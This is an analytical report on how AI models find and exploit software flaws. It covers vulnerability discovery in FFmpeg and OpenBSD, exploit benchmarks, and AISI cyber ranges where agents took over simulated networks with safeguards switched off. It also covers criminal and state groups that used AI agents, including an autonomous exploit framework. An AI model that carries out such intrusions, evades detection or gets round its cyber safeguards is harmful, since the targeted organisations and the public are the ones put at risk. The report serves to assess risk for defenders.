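Experts have long looked for flaws by reading code and asking what its author failed to consider. This works well but is slow, and large programs contain far more code than anyone can read closely. Automated static analysis tools search code, without running it, for patterns that often cause trouble, such as copying data without checking its length. They cover a lot of code but raise many false alarms. Fuzzing, or automated crash testing, runs a program on millions of random inputs and records which ones crash it. A crash is solid evidence of a bug, but fuzzing finds only the bugs it happens to trigger, and it tends to miss logic flaws, where the program does something it shouldn't without crashing, such as letting the wrong person log in.

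A language model can do some of what the human expert does. It can work out from the code what the programmer intended, form a hypothesis about where the program does something else, and write an input to test it. If the test fails, the model can use the result to form a better hypothesis.

One example is a flaw in FFmpeg, a program that nearly every major video service uses. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and numbers them from zero. It also uses 65,535 to mark places that belong to no slice. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so this causes no trouble. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is number 65,535, so the program mistakes an empty place for part of that slice and writes data where it shouldn't. A fuzzer is very unlikely to produce such a frame by chance, but someone who notices that the number has two meanings can work out the problem.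 Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed the flaw for 16 years before Anthropic's model found it.

### From one flaw to thousands

In November 2024, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program that runs on most phones. The researchers had given the agent the source code and some recent changes to it, and asked it to find problems similar to those the changes had fixed. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. Google then ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time and did not find the flaw, but its researchers thought a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably have done at least as well as the agent. They did not publish a cost. By August 2025, Google had announced 20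 more flaws that Big Sleep had found in other software.

That month, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams had built systems that had to find and fix flaws in open-source programs without human help. The systems had the source code and faced no defenders, and each task cost an average of about $152. The best-known results cover 70 flaws that the organisers had planted, of which the systems found 54 (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). These figures combine the results of all seven teams, so they overstate what any one system could do.

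The organisers can calculate a success rate for planted flaws because they know how many there are to find, but planted flaws may be easier or harder than real ones. The systems also found 18 real flaws, though nobody knows what share of the real flaws this was.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on real software, partly because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. In April 2026, the company announced the model and Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers early access so they could fix their software. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

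For most of these tests, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on their own isolated machine, with no defenders, and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file by how likely it was to contain one. Separate copies of the model then examined different files, and another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. The model could also find flaws without the source code, by reconstructing an approximate version from the finished program.

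A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. If there were 40 findings, the average cost was less than $500 each, and many were presumably minor. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

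Large numbers of reported flaws are useful only if most of them are real. A checking tool can automatically confirm errors in how a program handles memory. All 112 such bugs that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, reported in Firefox were real. No similar tool exists for logic flaws, so people have to check more of those reports. Professional reviewers examined 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89 percent of them. This is good evidence about those reports, but weaker evidence about the thousands that nobody had yet reviewed.

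Finding flaws this quickly makes fixing them the bottleneck for defenders. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws it had found. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had more than a thousand fixes in one month that autumn. AI is also finding flaws outside ordinary computers. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports that one set of flaws discovered in November put critical infrastructure and other systems at risk.

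### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Finding a flaw does not always give an attacker control of a machine, as three examples from Carlini and colleagues show. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD lets an attacker crash a machine remotely but not take control of it. The FFmpeg flaw can also crash the program, but the researchers thought it would be hard to use for anything more. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, was much more dangerous because it let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server that shared files in a certain way. Mythos Preview wrote the full exploit for it without human help.

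Modern software has built-in protections that make flaws difficult to exploit. For example, an operating system may store its parts at random places in memory, so an attacker with a flaw that lets them change memory doesn't know what they are changing. They need a second flaw that reveals where things are, and perhaps a third and fourth to get past other protections. Mythos Preview combined up to four flaws to gain full control of Linux machines where it already had an ordinary account. It also found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it could not turn any of them into a working exploit.

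This was still a large advance on earlier models. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. These exploits worked on the engine by itself, so an attacker would still have needed to get past the browser's other protections.

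Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, describe two tests by academic researchers that measure only the ability to exploit a flaw, not to find one. In ExploitBench, each model received a vulnerable version of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, along with the patch for one flaw. Mythos Preview took full control of the engine for 21 of the 41 flaws, which in a real browser would be like taking over one tab. No other model took full control for any of the flaws in the same set-up.

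ExploitGym covered 898 flaws in a wider range of software. The models received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours for each task. Some of the software's protections were turned off. Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended flaw in 157 cases (17 percent), compared with 15 cases for Opus 4.6. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview reached the goal through a different flaw.

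Models succeeded much more often in ExploitBench than in ExploitGym, but they had several attempts at each flaw and no two-hour limit, so the higher rate does not mean that ExploitBench's flaws were easier. ExploitGym's 17 percent is also a poor guide to what an attacker with more time and money could achieve.

Cheng and colleagues also tested models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Someone who exploits a flaw in one can take the money directly, without searching a company's network or negotiating a ransom. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in the test and took $35 million in simulated money. The researchers chose flaws that became public after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

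Newer tests require models to find the flaws themselves. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave the model current software and devices with no planted flaws and a goal, such as changing protected data. GPT-6 Astra reached the goal in 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a widely used database program and a browser's JavaScript engine, though the browser's sandbox, which normally contains such attacks, was off. It also found a way to let a phone app change or delete text messages when the app only had permission to read them.

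GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges that Irregular rated "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The ratings below that level were not very reliable, since the model solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges but 30 percent of the "Medium" ones. Still, current models can build exploits for some widely used, up-to-date software.

How much further AI models get may depend on why the remaining protections work. Carlini and colleagues distinguish protections that make an exploit impossible without another flaw from those that only make it tedious. A tedious step may discourage a human expert who has other things to do, but it is much less of an obstacle to an AI model. The failed attempts to attack Linux remotely suggest that several layers of protection could still stop Mythos Preview, but they don't show whether those layers would stop a better model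 or only slow it down.

There is also some evidence that models can help people without security skills. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take control of a program remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. This would be a new capability for those engineers, but it is only an anecdote about professional engineers at an AI company, and Anthropic did not test how they would have done with other tools.

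### Breaking into a whole network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the third task with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to carry it out. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

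The test range was easier to attack than many real networks. AISI gave the model network access at the start, no one was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

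A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial systems that the first version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version's 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones. This fits an argument that Epoch AI attributes to people sceptical of the alarm over Mythos, who say GPT-5.5 was about as good on various cyber tests but its launch caused much less concern.

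AISI also estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time human experts would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. But only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could no longer measure its limit.

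AISI therefore built harder ranges. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. AISI told each model to take over the Windows systems in the research department, but gave it no passwords and did not plant a route for it to find. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the range in every completed run, without human help; GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

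GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardened cyber range, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments and wrote or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

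This is much stronger evidence than the results from April, but several things made Zero Energy easier to attack than a well-defended company. It had automatic security software on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked the latest updates. An error in a router's settings also let the models reach protected systems directly, although AISI had intended them to break into the outer systems first. If this error made the attack easy, it did so in all 12 runs, which is one reason 12 successes against the same network are weaker evidence than successes against 12 different networks would be.

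The lack of people watching may matter even more. A security team would have had more than 15 hours to notice a typical run. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52 percent of tasks that involved evading detection, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it improved at nearly everything else. If an intrusion had five independent steps, each as hard to hide as those tasks, the model would get through all five unnoticed about 4 percent of the time. This is a reason for caution about the Zero Energy result rather than a forecast, because real steps are not independent and an attacker may only need to avoid notice until the data is stolen.

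Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not attack fully hardened targets is compatible with the model's success in Zero Energy, because that network was well designed but not fully patched, and nobody was monitoring it. But AISI expects that a bigger budget, a better agent framework or a human helper could improve the models' results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

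AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so its results do not show what a customer could do with the public versions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Open models have no such protection once somebody has altered them. In tests up to February 2026, AISI found that open models trailed the best closed models by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025, but this was before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 surpassed earlier models.

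The table shows how much the main tests differed.

| Test | What the AI was given | Defenders | Result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep on SQLite, 2024 | Source code and recent changes | None | One exploitable flaw | Not published |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | Source code with planted flaws | None | Found 54 of 70, patched 43 | About $152 per task |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, 2026 | Source code | None | Several dozen findings | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs |
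| Mythos Preview in ExploitBench, 2026 | Vulnerable program and the patch | Built-in protections only | Full control for 21 of 41 flaws | 300 turns per attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's tests, 2026 | Current software or devices and a goal | Varied, no success against full hardening | 86 of 226 challenges | Cheaper per success than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Mythos Preview in The Last Ones, 2026 | Access to a weakly protected network | None | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | 100 million tokens per attempt |
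| GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy, 2026 | Network access, no passwords | Automatic protection, nobody responding | 12 of 12 | Median of $168 per run |

### Could people have done the same?

AI is already faster than people in some cases. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. Cost is harder to compare because published figures usually cover only the model's computing, not the people who set up the test and checked the results. But an expert charging $100 an hour would charge $2,000 for the 20 hours of work in The Last Ones, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the much harder Zero Energy for a median of $168.

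People might not have been able to find this many flaws in practice, even if they could have found each one. If an expert needs a month to find and confirm a serious flaw, finding 3,000 would take 250 years of work, and the number of such experts is limited. Defenders have to deal with all 3,000, but an attacker gains very little from the last of them if the first ten already open the systems they want.

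A flaw's age is weaker evidence of a model's skill than it seems. The flaw in FreeBSD went unnoticed for 17 years, yet Carlini and colleagues call it relatively straightforward. They suggest that people skip some files because they assume somebody else has checked them, whereas a model can search almost every important file. The FFmpeg flaw is better evidence because people had tested that program intensively and still missed it, although the flaw is easy to understand once explained.

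In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for a flaw in V8 that worked almost every time, while known exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the test, had discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had rejected it as too complex. The model carried it out without any public information about the technique. Because experts had thought of the plan but judged it not worth the effort, the case supports Carlini and colleagues' view that AI weakens protections that rely on tedium, but not the stronger view that AI can do things people could never work out.

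Richard Horne, who heads the National Cyber Security Centre, takes a similar position. He said in November 2026 that the danger came from finding and exploiting long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale, and that it was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". The Zero Energy result a month later complicates this a little, since AISI reported that the models devised new techniques for some of the obstacles they met. Human experts might have devised the same techniques, though, and AISI did not run a human team on the same range for comparison.

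Two records in breaking encryption show how an old method can also produce a new result. RSA, a common form of encryption, depends on a very large number that is the product of two primes. Anyone who works out the primes can break the encryption. Researchers test progress on a published list of such numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September, using the company's coding agent Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude on 19 September.

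The agents did not discover a new way to factor numbers. They adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, the chips that also run AI models, and used machines that were otherwise idle. The best known method for numbers of this size, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990. For a number *N*, the work it requires grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

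By this formula, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. That is a large step, but more computing power and better software can achieve it without new mathematics.

Nobody had publicly broken a number that large before. A skilled team with the same GPUs could probably have adapted the software too, but none had done so in six years. That may partly reflect a lack of interest, since the prizes for factoring these numbers ended in 2007. The agents reduced the programming work enough for someone to try, which is acceleration even though no human team had reached the result.

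Weis said that many organisations with data-centre GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some older systems still use. Breaking one would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit record, according to the formula. A criminal with a copy of the agents' software would still need the GPUs.

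## Have attackers used flaws that AI found?

In tests, AI models can find unknown flaws and build exploits for them, but an attacker who uses AI this way has no reason to publish the result. To show that an attacker used a flaw that AI found, an investigator needs evidence that AI found it and that it then worked on a real victim. Investigators rarely have both, because an exploit left behind in a break-in seldom shows how its author learned of the flaw, and an AI company that sees a customer find a flaw may never learn where the customer used it.

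### The login bypass of May 2026

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Prominent cybercriminals were planning together to use it against many targets at once. The exploit attacked a popular open-source program that administrators use to manage computer systems through a web browser. Google alerted the program's developers and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

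The flaw let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the extra check (often a code sent to a phone) that many systems require after a password. The attacker still needed a valid username and password, but criminals trade in stolen logins. If the gang had working passwords for 1,000 of these systems, and 600 of them used two-factor authentication, the flaw would increase the number it could get into from 400 to 1,000.

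Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, mainly because the code had detailed help menus, long explanatory comments and a made-up severity score. Criminals have little reason to document code this thoroughly for themselves, so this is good evidence that a model wrote it. It is weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot to write the exploit.

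The type of flaw also gives Google's view some support. The program's developer had written an exception that contradicted the two-factor check, which is a logic flaw. Fuzzers tend to miss such flaws and language models are fairly good at finding them, though human reviewers can find them too. Google did not think the criminals had used its Gemini model, so it had no record of their conversations with the model that might have settled the question.

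The same report describes state-linked groups that also used AI to look for flaws. One group, UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a security expert and examine router software. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse already public flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thought the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. It did not report that either group had found a new flaw this way.

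### Students with a store of exploits

When Anthropic investigated GTG-10007, it had the kind of record that Google lacked, because the group did its research with Claude. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering, but they were not beginners. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations at another.

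The group had AI agents search for flaws in network and security appliances, the devices that connect and protect an organisation's computers. The agents suggested possible flaws, wrote exploits for them and revised the exploits until they worked on copies of the products in the group's lab. The searches continued while the group's members were away, and one produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group's main project was a major security product that companies install to detect intruders. The agents found several unknown flaws in it, which the group confirmed in its lab.

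This is the best public evidence that attackers can use AI to find unknown flaws. However, the monthly figure counts possible flaws, and Anthropic does not say how many of the dozen were real or serious. If only a third were real, the group would still have found at least four in a month, while a single zero-day can take an expert several months to find.

There is much less evidence that the group used these flaws against anyone. It targeted about fifty organisations and tried to break into the same kinds of appliances at several governments' offices, but Anthropic does not report that those attempts succeeded. The group did steal students' personal data from an education company, get into a retailer's systems and obtain citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia, but Anthropic does not link any of these breaches to the new flaws. It says the group got in partly through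 its automated exploits and partly through weak or stolen passwords and control panels left open to the internet.

A store of unused exploits is still dangerous because each one can be used against every owner of the product until the vendor learns of the flaw. Anthropic argues that two shortages used to limit hacking operations, one of working exploits and one of people skilled enough to use them. GTG-10007 eased the shortage of exploits. It is hard to say whether the students could have done this without AI, because one of them was already qualified enough to interview for a professional hacking job. But AI at least let a small group do far more of this research than it could have done by hand.

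### One hacktivist and four websites

By contrast, GTG-50029 used a flaw that worked on real victims, but there is less evidence of who found it. GTG-50029 was a single French speaker who attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. Anthropic calls the attacker a hacktivist, meaning one with political motives.

The attacker used a timing flaw in WordPress, software that runs a large share of the world's websites, to create an administrator account without a password. Nobody had publicly documented the flaw before. Claude helped write and debug the exploit and build a test site for it in a single session. The exploit then worked on at least four victims' websites.

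Anthropic credits Claude with developing the exploit but does not say whether Claude or the attacker first noticed the flaw. AI may well have found it, since the attacker had agents reviewing code and checking the findings of several models. Even if a person found it, going from a flaw to a working exploit in one session is good evidence that AI sped up the work. AI may also have given this attacker a new capability, though their skill without it is unknown.

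The hacktivist could have done a great deal of harm even without the WordPress flaw. The attacker got into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. If the four websites belonged to four different targets, the attacker probably used other methods to get into most of the rest. At a company that runs software for political campaigns, the attacker used a search function that the company had left exposed to take about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions.

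### A machine for reading patches

In September, Google had not yet seen attackers fully automate the process from finding a flaw to using it on a target, but two months later it had. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes a system called exploit_agent that Google found on a server its operator had left exposed. The system connected several AI models, some running on the attacker's own machines. It continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security update. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it without waiting for a person.

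The server also held data stolen from victims, which seem to have been mostly French media, entertainment and education websites. The system's settings included a comment in Russian telling the user to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat". Google did not name a group or a state.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. Google, as quoted there, claimed only that attackers had fully automated finding and exploiting flaws. Someone still had to set up the system. The server also held separate scripts for exploring networks and guessing passwords, so some of the stolen data may have come from guessed passwords rather than AI-built exploits. According to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026), Google did not disclose how many organisations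 the system had broken into, but said that some AI-generated exploits failed.

Exploit_agent works on N-days, not zero-days. When a vendor publishes an update, anyone can compare the new code with the old, and the changes often reveal the flaw they were meant to fix. Skilled attackers have studied updates this way for a long time. The vendor, or whoever reported the flaw, has already done the hardest part of the search. If a program has 500,000 lines of code and an update changes 40, a model has to analyze only those 40 lines and the code around them, and there is good reason to expect a flaw there. Google believes attackers may find studying updates more efficient than hunting for zero-days.

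Attackers can't use exploit_agent to break into a fully updated system, but its speed can still make a large difference because many owners take days or weeks to update. Suppose 100,000 websites run a program with a newly patched flaw, and each week half of the owners who haven't yet updated do so. If attackers need four weeks to build an exploit, 6,250 sites are still open to them. If AI builds the exploit in a day, about 90,600 are, more than 14 times as many. The freight company, which was three weeks late with its updates, would have been safe from an exploit that took four weeks to build but not from one built in a day. An automated system can also study updates to obscure programs that no human attacker would have bothered with.

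In late August 2026, attackers used two zero-days in PaperCut, software that manages office printers. Nobody has said that AI found those flaws, but once they were public, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Three days after that, a second wave of attacks hit hundreds of organisations, and at one of them the attackers gained control of the whole Windows network within minutes. The security company GreyNoise believes the second-wave attackers also built their exploits with AI, though this is an inference.

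Google found that automated attack frameworks left to run without restriction are easier to detect because they leave a noisy trail. Detection matters less to an attacker with thousands of targets than to a spy with a single target.

### Hundreds of exploits that mostly failed

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, gave attackers a much bigger opportunity. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that a security audit found one of the flaws in 2024. PHP's developers did not fix it then, partly because nobody knew how to use it to take over a server and partly because each possible fix risked breaking other software. In 2026, researchers who reviewed PHP with AI tools showed how serious the flaws were. The security company Calif reported them on 11 August, and OpenAI and two other companies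 also found them.

PHP's developers released the fix on 21 October. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but that most did not work and AI had probably written them. This qualifies the PaperCut case, because it shows that AI can quickly produce something that looks like an exploit but still fail to exploit a difficult flaw.

By 26 October, decoy servers and sensors run by a lab in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit the flaws, from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Nobody had yet seen attackers use an exploit that worked reliably across many kinds of server, although the security company Trail of Bits said it had built one but kept it private. One researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers that the researcher had set up to make the attack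 easy. Unit 42 had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew that claim because it could not confirm how the attackers got in.

Quick patching only partly explains why there were so few victims. Greig cites an estimate that at least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions of PHP too old to receive the fix. Attackers therefore had plenty of targets but were limited by the need for a reliable exploit. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, attributes the low number of victims partly to how hard the flaws were to exploit and partly to the big web hosts, which received the fix before the public did.

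Better-prepared attackers had more success. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts on 17 October, four days before the fix. Whittaker suggests that those attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. If they found the flaws themselves, they might have used AI, but nobody has shown that they did.

The most serious known attack came to light at the end of the month. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese attacker who took full control of 25 servers with AI-assisted exploits. Greig (2026) explains in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the attacker had tailored the PHP exploit to one brand of firewall. The exploit did not give full control by itself, so the attacker combined it with a separate flaw in Linux.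 The account comes from Dream, a security company. GreyNoise separately counted at least six successful uses of the PHP flaws.

Counting failed exploits can also mislead, because even if 299 out of 300 fail, attackers can copy the one that works. But nobody had published a reliable exploit in the first week, so attackers who could not tell why an AI's exploit had failed could not proceed. The attacker behind the 25 servers evidently could adapt an exploit to a particular product. The PHP case suggests that AI helped people who could test and correct its work much more than people who could only ask for an exploit and run it.

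It also shows another way for AI discoveries to reach attackers. The researchers got the flaws fixed, as they intended, but to fix a flaw, a vendor has to publish a change that attackers can study. Calif also released a video of its exploit by mistake. If defenders keep finding flaws with AI, attackers can exploit the resulting N-days without using AI to find zero-days themselves.

### Reach or speed?

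| Case | Did AI find the flaw? | Known use on victims | Evidence of reach | Evidence of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login bypass, May 2026 | Probably, judging by the code | None | Moderate, but the attacker needed a password | None |
| GTG-10007 | Yes | None clearly linked to the new flaws | Strong in the lab, unproven on victims | Strong, over a dozen possible flaws in a month |
| GTG-50029 | Unclear, but AI helped build the exploit | At least four websites | Moderate | Strong, one session to build the exploit |
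| Exploit_agent | Only after the vendor had fixed it | Stolen data, number of victims unknown | Weak, since updated systems were safe | Moderate, full automation but no published times |
| PHP flaws | Researchers' AI showed how serious they were | At least six successes in one count, 25 servers in another | Moderate, and mostly for skilled attackers | Weak, since most of the fast exploits failed |

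Attackers have used exploits that AI helped to build and flaws that researchers found with AI. It is likely, but not proven, that an attacker's own AI has found a zero-day that then worked on a victim, and GTG-50029 is the case that comes closest to proving it. None of the cases shows AI finding a flaw that skilled people could not have found, so the evidence that AI extends attackers' reach is limited to things that were new to these attackers.

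There is better evidence that AI speeds up attacks. This fits a statement in November by John Hultquist of Google that most attackers were "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Similarly, Anthropic considers AI-built exploits a smaller danger than the help AI gives with the rest of an attack.

Both companies can judge only the attacks they detect. A gang that sends an exploit to thousands of websites will soon hit a decoy server, while a spy agency that uses a zero-day once may escape notice, so published cases likely understate how often skilled attackers use AI to find new flaws. None of Anthropic's cases involved its Mythos models, which in tests were far better at building exploits than the models these attackers had.

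## Do the figures on attacks and losses show an effect of AI?

Individual cases show what some attackers did with AI, but not whether AI has increased attacks or losses overall. Statistics might show this, and the two sides of the dispute predict different changes in them. If AI mainly speeds up ordinary crime, familiar kinds of incidents should become more common, and attackers should start using newly published flaws sooner. If it mainly provides new capability, attackers should use more zero-days and break into hardened targets more often.

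These predictions overlap, because an AI model that finds the same flaws that people find, only faster, would also increase the number of zero-days. Breaches of well-defended targets would be a clearer sign of new capability, but none of the main statistics records how strong the victims' defenses were.

### Counting published cases

The most direct count is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online record of reported attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or probably did. On 17 November 2026 it listed 289 cases: 5 from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. Besides break-ins, the entries include phone calls with cloned voices and romance scams with AI-generated pictures.

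The record counts published reports, as its editors stress, and reports can increase even if attacks don't. Suppose 1,000 attacks used AI in each of the last two years, and the share that somebody noticed and wrote up rose from 8 to 18 percent. The record would show 80 cases in the first year and 180 in the second. Five of the 27 cases from 2024 are the state-linked groups that Microsoft and OpenAI announced together that February. Most AI use never gets such publicity. Anthropic's study of banned users alone covered 832 accounts, although many of those users may never have attacked anyone.

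The record also separates cases in which AI only assisted a person from those in which it did attack work, either alone or semi-autonomously. AI did attack work in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. From 2025 to 2026, cases of attack work rose sixfold, while cases of assistance rose by about half, from 67 to 98. More publicity for AI crime in general would have raised both equally, so publicity could account for the difference only if cases of attack work had become about four times as likely to be written up, relative to the others. They probably did become somewhat more likely to be written up, since an attack by an AI agent makes a better story. But free agent frameworks also spread among attackers in 2026, so some of the increase in autonomy is probably real.

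Even so, the total number of attacks may not have risen. A gang that replaces its old scripts with an AI agent adds a case to the record of AI-assisted attacks even if it attacks the same number of companies as before.

### Zero-days and N-days both increased

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts the software flaws that attackers exploited, whether or not they used AI. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google recorded 127 of these flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The table converts the totals into monthly rates. The N-day row is the total minus the zero-days, so it is approximate.

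| Flaws used by attackers, per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 | Up by two thirds |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | Up by more than a third |
| N-days | 2.6 | 6.6 | About 2.5 times as many |
| Flaws that Google rates high risk | 2.3 | 9.4 | Four times as many |

N-days grew fastest, which fits the view that AI accelerates ordinary crime. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google attributed the growth to attackers quickly building exploits for high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". But zero-days account for about three of the seven additional flaws a month, which gives some support to the view that AI provides new capability.

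Zero-day counts showed little sign of an effect from AI before 2026. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The yearly total had stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. The first eight months of 2026 had about 88, at 11 a month, which put the year on course for a record.

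Much of this increase may come from August 2026 alone. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days that month, compared with 11 a month "earlier in 2026". However, the 11 seems to be the average for January through August. If so, the other seven months averaged only about 9.4, not far above the 2025 level.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain August's count. If zero-days appeared independently at a steady rate of eight a month, fewer than one month in 10,000 would have 22 or more. But they often appear in groups, because attackers combine several flaws in one exploit and a single investigation can uncover them all. Charrier and colleagues say this inflated the count for phones in 2025, when some exploits used three or more flaws and researchers recovered more exploits in full.

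Growth in the spyware business could also raise the zero-day count without any help from AI. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to companies that sell spyware, and their customers, than to traditional state espionage groups. The number used by criminals seeking money would be a better test of whether AI gives ordinary criminals new capability. Charrier and colleagues attributed ten zero-days to such groups in 2023, five in 2024 and nine in 2025, which shows no clear trend.

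The count can also rise because detection improves, or fall because attackers get better at hiding. Fewer than 10 percent of the zero-days in 2025 were in browsers. Charrier and colleagues think this is partly because browsers have become harder to attack and partly because attackers have become harder to observe.

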